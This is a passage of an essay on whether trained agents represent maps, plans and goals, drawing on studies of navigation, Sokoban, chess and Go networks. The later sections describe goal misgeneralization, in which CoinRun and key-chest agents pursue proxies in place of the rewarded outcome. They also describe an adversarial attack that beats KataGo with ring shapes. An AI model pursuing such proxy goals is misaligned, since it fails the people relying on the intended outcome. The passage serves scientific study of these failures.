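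Blind agents seem to store the layout because they need to. Those trained in a single house with fixed coordinates learned the shortest paths in that house, then failed every trial in a new one. Agents with a depth camera received the same information as the blind agents and more, but the researchers found no convincing evidence of maps in their memories. Brooks would have predicted this, since an agent that can see a wall has less reason to remember it.

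Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour like taking shortcuts. They grant that their agents don't meet a stricter definition, on which an agent with a map can reach any goal from anywhere. The second agents only had to travel between the two ends of the first agent's path. The study shows that the memory carries information about the layout and that another agent can use it. It leaves open whether the memory can be wrong in the way that a map can. To find out, the researchers would have to check whether an agent that goes the wrong way is taking a route that would have worked if the layout in its memory had been correct.

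### Networks with grid cells

A rat's brain contains neurons called grid cells, each of which fires at many places in a room. These places form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Neuroscientists think the cells help with path integration, and perhaps with working out the direct line to a goal.

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a recurrent network to track its position in a square arena from its speed and turning alone. This part of the study used supervised learning, in which the correct output at each step was the activity of simulated place cells (cells that each respond to one spot) and head-direction cells. After training, 129 of the 512 units in one layer, about 25%, had hexagonal activity patterns like those of grid cells, although the researchers had not specified these patterns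 in the training.

The researchers then connected this network to a policy that they trained by reinforcement learning to find a hidden goal. Whenever the agent reached the goal, the system saved the activity of the layer with the grid-like units and supplied it to the policy from then on as a record of the goal's location. In one test, the researchers replaced this record with the activity for a different place. The agent went directly to that place and circled around, although nothing was there.

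This intervention is clean because the policy received no extra training on false records. It comes much closer than the memory transplant to showing that the agent uses the saved activity. That activity also works like information about a place rather than a trigger, since it leads the agent to the same spot from different starting points. It even makes sense to call the false record wrong, because the agent did what would have been right if the goal had been at the recorded place.

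The agent also passed versions of Tolman's test. In one maze, the researchers kept the shortest corridors closed at both ends throughout training, so the agent could not enter them or see inside. When they opened the corridors, the agent used them. An agent that received the correct place-cell activity instead of the grid-like code did not reliably take such shortcuts. DeepMind, the company where most of the team worked, concluded that the grid-like units were "critical" for this kind of navigation. Silencing the most grid-like units in the record of the goal hurt performance more than silencing other units.

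None of this shows that an agent will build a map just by learning to earn reward. The researchers supplied the correct positions during training and designed the system to save a record of the goal. Like the ant, the agent needed only the direction of the goal to take its shortcuts, so an agent can pass Tolman's test by using coordinates and trying open doors.

The resemblance to rats is also weaker evidence than it first seemed. Banino and colleagues themselves found that grid-like units appeared only when they used a technique such as randomly silencing half the layer's units during training. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022) that grid-like units depend on design choices like this, not just on the task. One such choice is the shape of the target activity. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review,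 describes a network that developed grid cells when its targets were place cells with a peak of activity surrounded by a dip. In other models, the researchers had built in the division of grid cells into groups. The review nevertheless argues that networks trained for path integration naturally develop at least one group of grid cells.

Whoever is right, a hexagonal pattern is poor evidence of a map. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. The experiment with the false record would be just as informative if the units had shown no hexagonal pattern or any other resemblance to cells in a rat's brain.

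### A model of Manhattan taxi routes

The best-known case of skilled navigation apparently without a map comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Transformers, the type of network used in language models, learned to predict the next direction in routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions such as "NE". The networks received no reward and did not control a vehicle, so they are not agents in the same sense as the blind navigators, but they also had no sentences to learn from.

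The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, meaning there was a street in that direction. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path on 97% of new trips. A linear probe could usually identify the intersection a route had reached.

Vafa and colleagues thought these tests were too easy, because many intersections allow the same turns. A network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn, and its mistake may only show up several turns later. So they took pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and one trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50.

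Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map that would fit the second network's routes. The result had streets running in impossible directions and passing over one another. Occasional errors alone don't explain this, since correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one. Finally, they forced detours by replacing 10% of the turns made by the network trained on shortest routes with random legal ones, and only 8% of its routes remained valid. They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

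Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random wanderings and came to a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations whenever a route was there and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction in activation space. At one layer, these directions identified the current intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

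They then edited the activations. They chose two intersections, each one move from the destination but requiring different moves, and gave the network a route to the first. In the activations, they subtracted the first intersection's direction and added the second's. The network then usually continued as if it were at the second intersection, choosing the right move from there in 93% of 200 trials. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of trials with the directions of random intersections.

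The network had learned about streets too. Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's direction to the network's state, then gave the network a legal move. For 76.6% of the streets they tested, the direction that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. This is a small world model in the strict sense, because it captures how a move changes the taxi's position. A separate part of the network's state encoded the compass bearing of the destination. After the researchers removed it, the network still made legal turns but was bad at reaching distant destinations.

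The routes implied such a strange map because the network can misidentify the intersection the taxi is at, even with an accurate map. It has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into a space with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap. Forced detours produce many long trips that are still far from the destination, which hardly ever occurred in training. On these trips, the signal for the true intersection gets weak. The signal for another intersection can then become the strongest, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

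Two findings support this account. The activations encoded the correct shared intersection for all 146 pairs of routes examined from Vafa and colleagues' test, even though the model failed the test on 94 of them. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true intersection throughout each trip, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. With forced detours, however, success rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so a weak position signal at that layer can't be the only problem.

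The explanation also helps test for misrepresentation, which is usually the hardest condition to test. In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the signal for a wrong intersection clearly dominated, and removing it made the illegal turn much less likely. We would expect these mistakes if the state represents an intersection and is sometimes wrong about which one. The other illegal turns mostly involved more general noise, which is closer to a loss of information than to misrepresentation.

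The table supports Vafa and colleagues' conclusion much more strongly for the network trained on shortest routes. The networks differ in size as well as training, but a large network trained on slightly varied shortest routes did about as badly as the one trained on shortest routes.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wanderings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid routes when 75% of turns are replaced with the network's least favoured legal turn (Vafa and colleagues) | 0% | 51% |
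| Intersections that the activations identify at least 90% of the time (Beckmann and colleagues) | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Streets that a probe can recover | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Intersections where editing the encoded position usually works | 14.9% | 94.0% |

So the network that gave nearly perfect directions had the worse map, and we can't infer from the quality of a network's directions whether it has a map. A network trained only on efficient routes can give good directions without learning much about other streets, whereas random routes cover all the streets.

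Of these systems, the network trained on random wanderings comes closest to meeting every condition for representation. Its states carry information about intersections, editing them redirects its route, and some of its errors make sense as mistakes about where it is. But the network learned to match the next direction in a list, like the imitator that copied the corridor agent's moves, so on Dretske's account its states might be about positions in the data rather than streets. The blind agents don't have this problem, because training strengthened whatever got them to their goals. Wijmans and colleagues don't explain in detail, though, how those agents store the layout of a house. If researchers could find the activations that encode a particular wall, they could edit them to encode a wall that isn't there and see whether the agent walks around it.

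## Do game-playing agents represent moves they have not yet made?

If the corridor agent's state B is about the lamp or the food, it is about something that has already happened or is already in place. A state about a future move would be about something that doesn't exist yet. The move can't have caused the state, and nothing on the board shows it, so we can't explain the state as a trace of what the agent has sensed.

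A good test has to look well beyond the next move, because any network that picks a move must contain activations that determine that move just before the output, but it doesn't have to settle what it will do ten moves later.

Most game-playing programs can see the whole board, which complicates the question. If a program follows a fixed rule in a one-player puzzle without chance, the opening board determines every move it will make. Its internal state then adds no information about those moves, so Marstaller and colleagues' measure R would be 0 however well the program planned. But it takes a lot of computation to work out a box's position 20 moves ahead from the current board. If a simple probe can read that position from a network's activations but not from the board, the network has done much of that computation.

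### Planning in a model-free Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that had learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning. Agents of this design do better when they get extra time before moving, and they outperform MuZero, a program that plans with a learned world model. Still, a large set of learned habits might produce the same behaviour without planning.

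The agent's network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board. Before each move, the network runs three rounds of computation, called ticks. For every square, the researchers tried to predict two things about the rest of the game: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The possible answers to each were up, down, left, right and never. The researchers got the correct answers by letting the agent finish the game and recording what it did.

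Their linear probes used only the 32 activations at the square in question, so each had just 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares helped the raw-board probes a great deal but hardly helped the activation probes. So the network stores each square's part of the plan in its activations at that square.

When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. In one game, the arrows first followed a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. The network had corrected a bad plan without first losing a game. Geiger and colleagues suggested that we can count a state as an error when a larger system tends to correct it, and the blocked route is a fair example.

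To see how plans develop, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Neither the agent nor the boxes moved, but the probes' predictions improved over those ticks. This shows that the activations came to match the agent's later moves more closely, though those moves could still have followed a bad plan. However, the extra ticks also helped the agent solve more puzzles. Among versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those whose plans were easier to read also tended to gain more from the extra ticks.

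### Forcing the agent to take the long way round

Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Both counts include rotated and mirrored copies. The agent took the short route when its plans were not edited.

Each probe had learned one direction in activation space for each of its five answers. At every step, the researchers added the direction for "never" to the activations at the squares on the short route. They also added the direction for the appropriate arrow at the square where the long route began, until the agent had followed that arrow. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random directions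 of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control for the agent's route at the third layer is less reassuring than its average suggests. The standard deviation across the five sets of random directions was 37.9 percentage points, so some sets must have worked quite often. This may be because there were only two routes, and anything that interferes with taking the short one can send the agent down the other. The result for boxes at the third layer is more convincing, because random directions almost never worked there.

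The probes' answers describe what the agent is going to do, and changing the states they read changed its route. Changing a mere forecast of its behaviour would not have done that, so these states work as plans, and their content is at least partly directive. They are also more than triggers, because the researchers only marked the short route as closed and supplied a single arrow on the long one, and the agent had to find the rest of the way itself. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows also changed on squares that nobody had edited.

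### How the network extends and prunes a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered another network of this design. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all the channels and could interpret all but 21. They called 59 of the interpretable channels path channels. A high value on a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it to the right.

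The researchers checked these labels by erasing what a channel had carried over from earlier steps and letting the network recompute it from the current observation. Doing this to all the path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

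The network builds its plans with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies the same way at every square. Suppose a box stands three squares to the left of a target, with open floor between them. The agent needs to push the box right three times, so the "right" channel should end up high on the box's square and the next two squares. One set of kernels raises the channel near the box and just before the target. Other kernels then copy high values one square to the right, extending the plan forwards from the box, or one square to the left, extending it backwards from the target, until the two ends meet. Weaker kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, which lets a path turn a corner.

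If a wall blocks a planned path, the network puts a negative value at the wall, and the kernels that extend paths spread this value back along the path. The last part of the plan fades, and another route can replace the blocked one. Where two routes are equally good, the direction with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this in one such puzzle, both routes stayed active. The network can also store plans for different times in separate channels. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the agent has made the first.

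A kernel that copies a value one square to the right encodes the fact that pushing a box right in the game moves it one square. This is part of a world model in the strict sense, and it formed in an agent that engineers had built without one.

Training favours short solutions because each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't encode a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet sooner. Brown argued that an agent can be sensitive to time without representing it, and something similar seems true of this network and route length.

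The study also showed that a probe can find a real representation but misidentify some of the channels that carry it. Earlier probes of this network had given weight both to path channels and to channels that merely accompanied them. Directly editing the agent-movement channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for editing along a probe's direction. For box movements, the figures were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%.

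Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks that they trained separately. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The design also helped the network, because its activations already formed a grid like the board, though training determined what the network stored on that grid.

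### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess program that relies on a neural network. The network normally guides a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without this search. Used this way, the network processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move, so any looking ahead has to happen inside the network. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

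The network's developers trained it to match the results of searches guided by an earlier version of it. This makes it more like the network that copied the corridor agent's moves than like the corridor agent itself, so the network alone may not be an agent by Butlin's standard. The Sokoban agent doesn't raise this problem because it learned from reward.

Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that have a single best line and that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. White should play the knight move only because of the rook move that follows.

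Leela's network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. To see which activations mattered, the researchers altered each puzzle slightly, for instance by removing a piece, and copied activations from the altered position into the network's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. They chose alterations that greatly affected Leela but barely affected the weaker network, so that simple features of the position were unlikely to explain the results.

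In the middle layers, the network's choice of first move depended unusually heavily on the square where the third move would land. Patching that square at the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the next most influential square gave an average reduction of only 0.55.

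In later layers, the landing square of the first move became the important one, which suggests that the network moves information from the third move to the first. Jenner and colleagues found a connection that does this. Leela is a transformer, and its components called attention heads pass information between squares. In one head, a single number controls how much information passes from the third move's square to the first move's. When the researchers set that number to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Removing all 4,095 of the head's other connections at once had a much smaller effect.

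A simple probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. But most of these experiments disrupted Leela's choice without redirecting it. Bush and colleagues redirected routes in Sokoban, but nobody made Leela play as if its third move would be different. The puzzles were also unusually tactical. In 83% of them, the first two moves landed on the same square, typically because the first player had sacrificed a piece. The results were weaker in the rest.

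Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, though by very different amounts. For the seventh move, the probe's accuracy was low but better than on an untrained network. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had studied seemed to respond to the same pattern of captures whether it came at the start of a line or two or four moves later. We would not expect this if the network had memorised a separate trick for each distance.

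Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles in which Leela was almost evenly split between two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to begin the other. This is closer to redirecting Leela's choice, and it suggests the network takes both lines into account.

Cruz acknowledges that none of this can distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. But a network could represent a future move through pattern matching alone, just as a player who recognises a familiar checkmate without calculating anything may still have in mind that her rook is going to h4. Pattern matching would count against representation only if the activations on h4 concerned nothing but the present position, such as the fact that a rook can reach that square.

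### When Leela finds a move and doesn't play it

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek worked out which move Leela would have chosen at each layer if the later layers had added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the network's final output didn't. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

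Leela appears to look ahead even in the puzzles it fails to solve. When the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles, they got similar results. The third move's landing square was still unusually important, and cutting the same single connection still made the correct move less likely. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solves. In 63.4% of the failed puzzles, the correct move ranked first until the network's last stage of processing.

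About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers increasingly favour safe play, such as protecting the king. To test whether this preference caused the forgetting, they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

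Some of that improvement may come from bolder play, which tends to solve more puzzles whether or not the network had already found the answer. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also led the network to solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. But it solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones in that set, where an earlier layer had found the move.

Leela was not trained to show this caution in these positions. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that generates Leela's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Caution presumably helps in most games, but the network also applies it in some positions where it is a mistake.

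When Leela declined a checkmate in these puzzles, its network still contained a state about the winning continuation. This state made the winning move more likely, but not likely enough for Leela to choose it, so someone who only watched it play would wrongly conclude that it hadn't seen the checkmate. Among the taxi-route networks, the one that gave nearly perfect directions had the worse map. Success or failure at a task therefore doesn't show whether an agent has the relevant representation. Tests of behaviour can still narrow down the possibilities, especially when they vary the task.

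The forgotten puzzles also show that a system can use a state to a greater or lesser degree. Leela uses its look-ahead, in Baker and colleagues' sense, even when it plays a different move. So we should not expect to predict what an agent will do from one of its representations alone.

### Concepts that nobody taught AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the program on which Leela is modelled, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found that probes could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network. Many of these concepts became readable around the stage of training when the program's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

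Unlike a language model, AlphaZero can't have picked up a concept such as "king safety" from people's writing, and nothing in its training encouraged it to resemble a human player. Most likely, some distinctions are useful for playing the game well, so people and programs both learn them. This makes it more plausible that an internal state matching one of these concepts has content of its own, though the probes alone don't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts when it picks a move.

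Looking for human concepts also limits what researchers can find. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts without deciding in advance what they would be. They had already found that AlphaZero's games contain features missing from human games. They then used its training history to pick out complex positions, extracted candidate concepts, and gave example positions to four of the world's top grandmasters to see whether people could understand and apply the concepts.

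A common worry is that researchers label activations with whatever words they happen to have, when a direction in activation space might pick out an arbitrary collection of positions. Teaching the concepts to grandmasters is a useful check. If grandmasters can study some examples and then use the idea in positions they haven't seen, the positions must have something in common that matters in chess, even if no language has a word for it. The method is limited because it finds only concepts that the network stores as simple linear directions, and a plan may involve several concepts at once.

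### Why strong Go programs lose to rings of stones

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is more than it needs to beat the best human players.

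It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the group. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. Often that estimate fell sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have beaten several other strong programs in the same way.

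KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker could hardly win. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two more defences. For the first defence, they trained KataGo and the attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which applies the same small kernels across the whole board, to find out whether the convolutional design made KataGo vulnerable to attack.

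| Network under attack | Positions searched per move | Games lost to the ring attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on some rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

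The attackers differ from row to row, so the percentages don't measure steady progress or decline. After retraining, attacks took more computation to find, and each retrained network could usually beat the attackers it had already met, but none could reliably beat a new one. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining produced rings that differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but a network that had learned to deal with one kind of ring often failed against another.

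KataGo may lack a concept or have a faulty one. Tseng and colleagues say that Go programs "fail to represent" ring shapes, which suggests a missing concept. KataGo's developer proposed a more detailed explanation, in which the network has learned to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. He suspected that the network's convolutional design was the cause. The transformer's losses are evidence against that suspicion, but a transformer could also have learned a local method.

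Wang and colleagues also found that a few channels deep in KataGo's network responded very differently to a ring than to a nearly identical position in which the ring was broken. Retraining changed those channels' responses in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The original network therefore distinguished the two positions to some extent, but its response might have concerned only its mistaken judgement of the ring rather than the ring itself.

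The evidence best fits KataGo having a faulty concept of safety and no general concept of a ring. A program that couldn't tell safe groups from endangered ones couldn't play Go well, and KataGo judges ordinary groups extremely well. Its mistakes about rings are also confident and systematic, whereas its judgments should be uncertain if it had merely failed to track the group.

On theories that tie content to training, KataGo's state stood for safety, because judging groups safe helped it win practice games when those groups did survive. This answers the objection, also raised about the faulty corridor agent, that the state only ever stood for "safe, or part of a ring" and so was never wrong. The error is clearer in KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning, because the developers trained that output to predict the result of the game. On any account that allows the network to represent its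 prospects at all, an estimate of 99% one move before disaster misrepresents them.

The way the networks learn shows that they lack the concept. A novice who hears about the trick can then defend against it, whatever stones are inside the ring. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on ring positions for well over a year, but it still lost more than half its games to an attacker that built a bigger ring.

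## Do these agents represent what they are after?

The plans inside the Sokoban agent specify which way it will push each box. The agent could have these plans without representing its goal, which is to get every box onto a target. Engineers rewarded the agent for achieving this goal, but a reward can shape an agent without being represented inside it.

### Reward, value and goal

A reward goes to the training algorithm and is never an input to the agent's network. If the corridor agent earns the same rewards as in Bakker's maze, 4 for a correct turn and −0.1 for a wrong one, the engineers can switch these rewards off after training without changing any of its turns. A value estimate is a prediction, made by the agent or by a critic, of how much reward will follow. A represented goal would be a state that stands for an outcome, such as reaching the food, and guides the agent towards it by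 whatever actions the situation requires.

In one simple kind of reinforcement learning, the algorithm changes the weights after each trial by

learning rate × reward × the direction that makes the trial's actions more likely

Suppose engineers train one corridor agent with a learning rate of 0.01 and the rewards above, and a second with a learning rate of 0.005 and both rewards doubled. For a correct turn, the learning rate times the reward is 0.04 for both agents. If they start with the same weights and happen to try the same actions, training will produce identical networks. The reward shaped both networks, but neither represents its size, because no state in either one tracks it. A critic, by contrast, would learn to predict about 4 for the first agent and 8 for the second.

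An agent can also behave as if it were after something other than what it was rewarded for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

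### Making the outcome worthless

A rat that presses a lever for sugar may be pressing to get the sugar, or just out of a habit formed by past rewards. To find out which, psychologists make the outcome worthless and check whether the behaviour changes before the animal can relearn it. In a 1982 study, Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then separately paired the sugar with illness. Back at the lever, the rats stopped pressing. They received no sugar during this test, so they could not have learned to stop from a bad result of pressing. Rats that had trained for much longer kept pressing.

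People have habits like this too, such as taking the turn towards an old address after moving house. Drummond and Niv (2024) point out that habits needn't be irrational or insensitive to circumstances. Someone walking home out of habit still turns at the correct junction, and the habit formed because that turn led to good results in the past. So skilful, flexible behaviour does not show that an agent is pursuing an outcome it represents.

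Suppose two versions of the corridor agent are trained where, after a blue lamp, the left-hand door leads to food, worth 4, and the right-hand door leads to an empty room, worth −0.1. A plain value-learning agent stores these two numbers as the values of turning left and right in state B. A model-based agent stores which room each turn leads to and, separately, what each room is worth. The food is then made poisonous, so that it gives −4. The experimenters place both agents directly in the food room several times, then return them to the corridor.

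The value-learning agent turns left. Its algorithm changes the value of a turn only when the agent makes that turn, so the value of turning left is still 4. If its learning rate is 0.5, each mistake moves that value halfway to −4:

after the first mistake: 4 + 0.5 × (−4 − 4) = 0

after the second: 0 + 0.5 × (−4 − 0) = −2

Since 0 is still better than −0.1, the agent doesn't turn right until the third trial. The model-based agent turns right on the first trial because it works out that turning left leads to the food room and that the food room is now worth −4.

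The value-learning agent has an estimate that turned out to be wrong, but nothing connects that estimate with food, because water worth 4 would have produced the same number. The model-based agent can combine what it knows about the doors with news about the food. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest this ability to combine goals with new knowledge is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

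Psychologists have often equated habits with model-free learning and goal-directed action with model-based learning. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that this mapping needs revision. Some models explain habits by repetition alone, so an animal that keeps pressing may not be estimating value at all. The label "model-free" is an even poorer guide to how a trained network such as the Sokoban agent works. The test also requires an agent that can register the change. If a network's weights are frozen and its memory can't store the fact that the food is now poisonous, it will fail whether or not it represents food. Researchers who study frozen networks have therefore tended to move the outcome instead of devaluing it.

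### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

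An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

We could describe the agent in at least three ways. Perhaps it wanted the coin and wrongly took it to be at the end. Perhaps it was trying to reach the end. Or perhaps it had no goal state, only responses that moved it right and over obstacles. All three fit its behaviour in the ordinary levels, but they predict different behaviour in unusual ones.

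| Description | If it reaches the end and finds no coin | If the only way to the end starts by going left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It wanted the coin and was mistaken about where it was | stops or searches | goes left |
| It was trying to reach the end wall | stays at the wall | goes left |
| It had responses but no goal state | keeps moving right | gets stuck |

Langosco and colleagues ran something close to the first test by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. This counts against the first two descriptions, though a defender of the second could say that the agent was trying to get as far right as possible. CoinRun levels run from left to right, so they don't provide the second test. That test matters because Ward proposes that a state that directs behaviour is a representation, and not just a trigger, only if it can help to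 bring about an outcome through different behaviours. If the agent went left in order to get right, its success would be much harder to explain as a tendency to move right.

The critic's value estimates did not match the policy's behaviour. Across 950 images, the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, they were highest just before the agent went through, which favoured stopping there, but the policy kept going. We therefore can't infer the policy's goal from the critic's estimates, even when those estimates are very clear.

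Despite this failure, the agent could learn to seek coins when their position varied in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at seeking it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere. In the original training, running right always led to the coin, so nothing rewarded the agent for noticing where the coin was.

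Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective fact about an agent's goals. They criticise a measure on which an agent is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising some quantity. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so on this measure a search is indistinguishable from a random walk. They also ask how finely we should specify a goal. A mouse that heads for some cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might want to eat now or later. We can always add another detail, and no measure they consider determines how much detail is enough.

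Some descriptions of what an agent is after are better than others, even when it's unclear how detailed they should be. The dispute about whether the frog's state is about flies or food raises a similar problem. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so "a line of any colour" is a bad description of what it was after, though we still can't say exactly what that was. Researchers can also look inside the network for a state that picks out the destination, so they don't have to rely on behaviour alone.

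### A maze network with an editable cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with another of Langosco's agents. The agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 region in the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, the researchers used three distances in the maze to predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for the length of the path to it.

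About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. In 11 of them, the researchers saw high activations at the place corresponding to the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. We shouldn't expect the first figure to be 100%, because a different location may call for the same move. The second figure suggests that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location.

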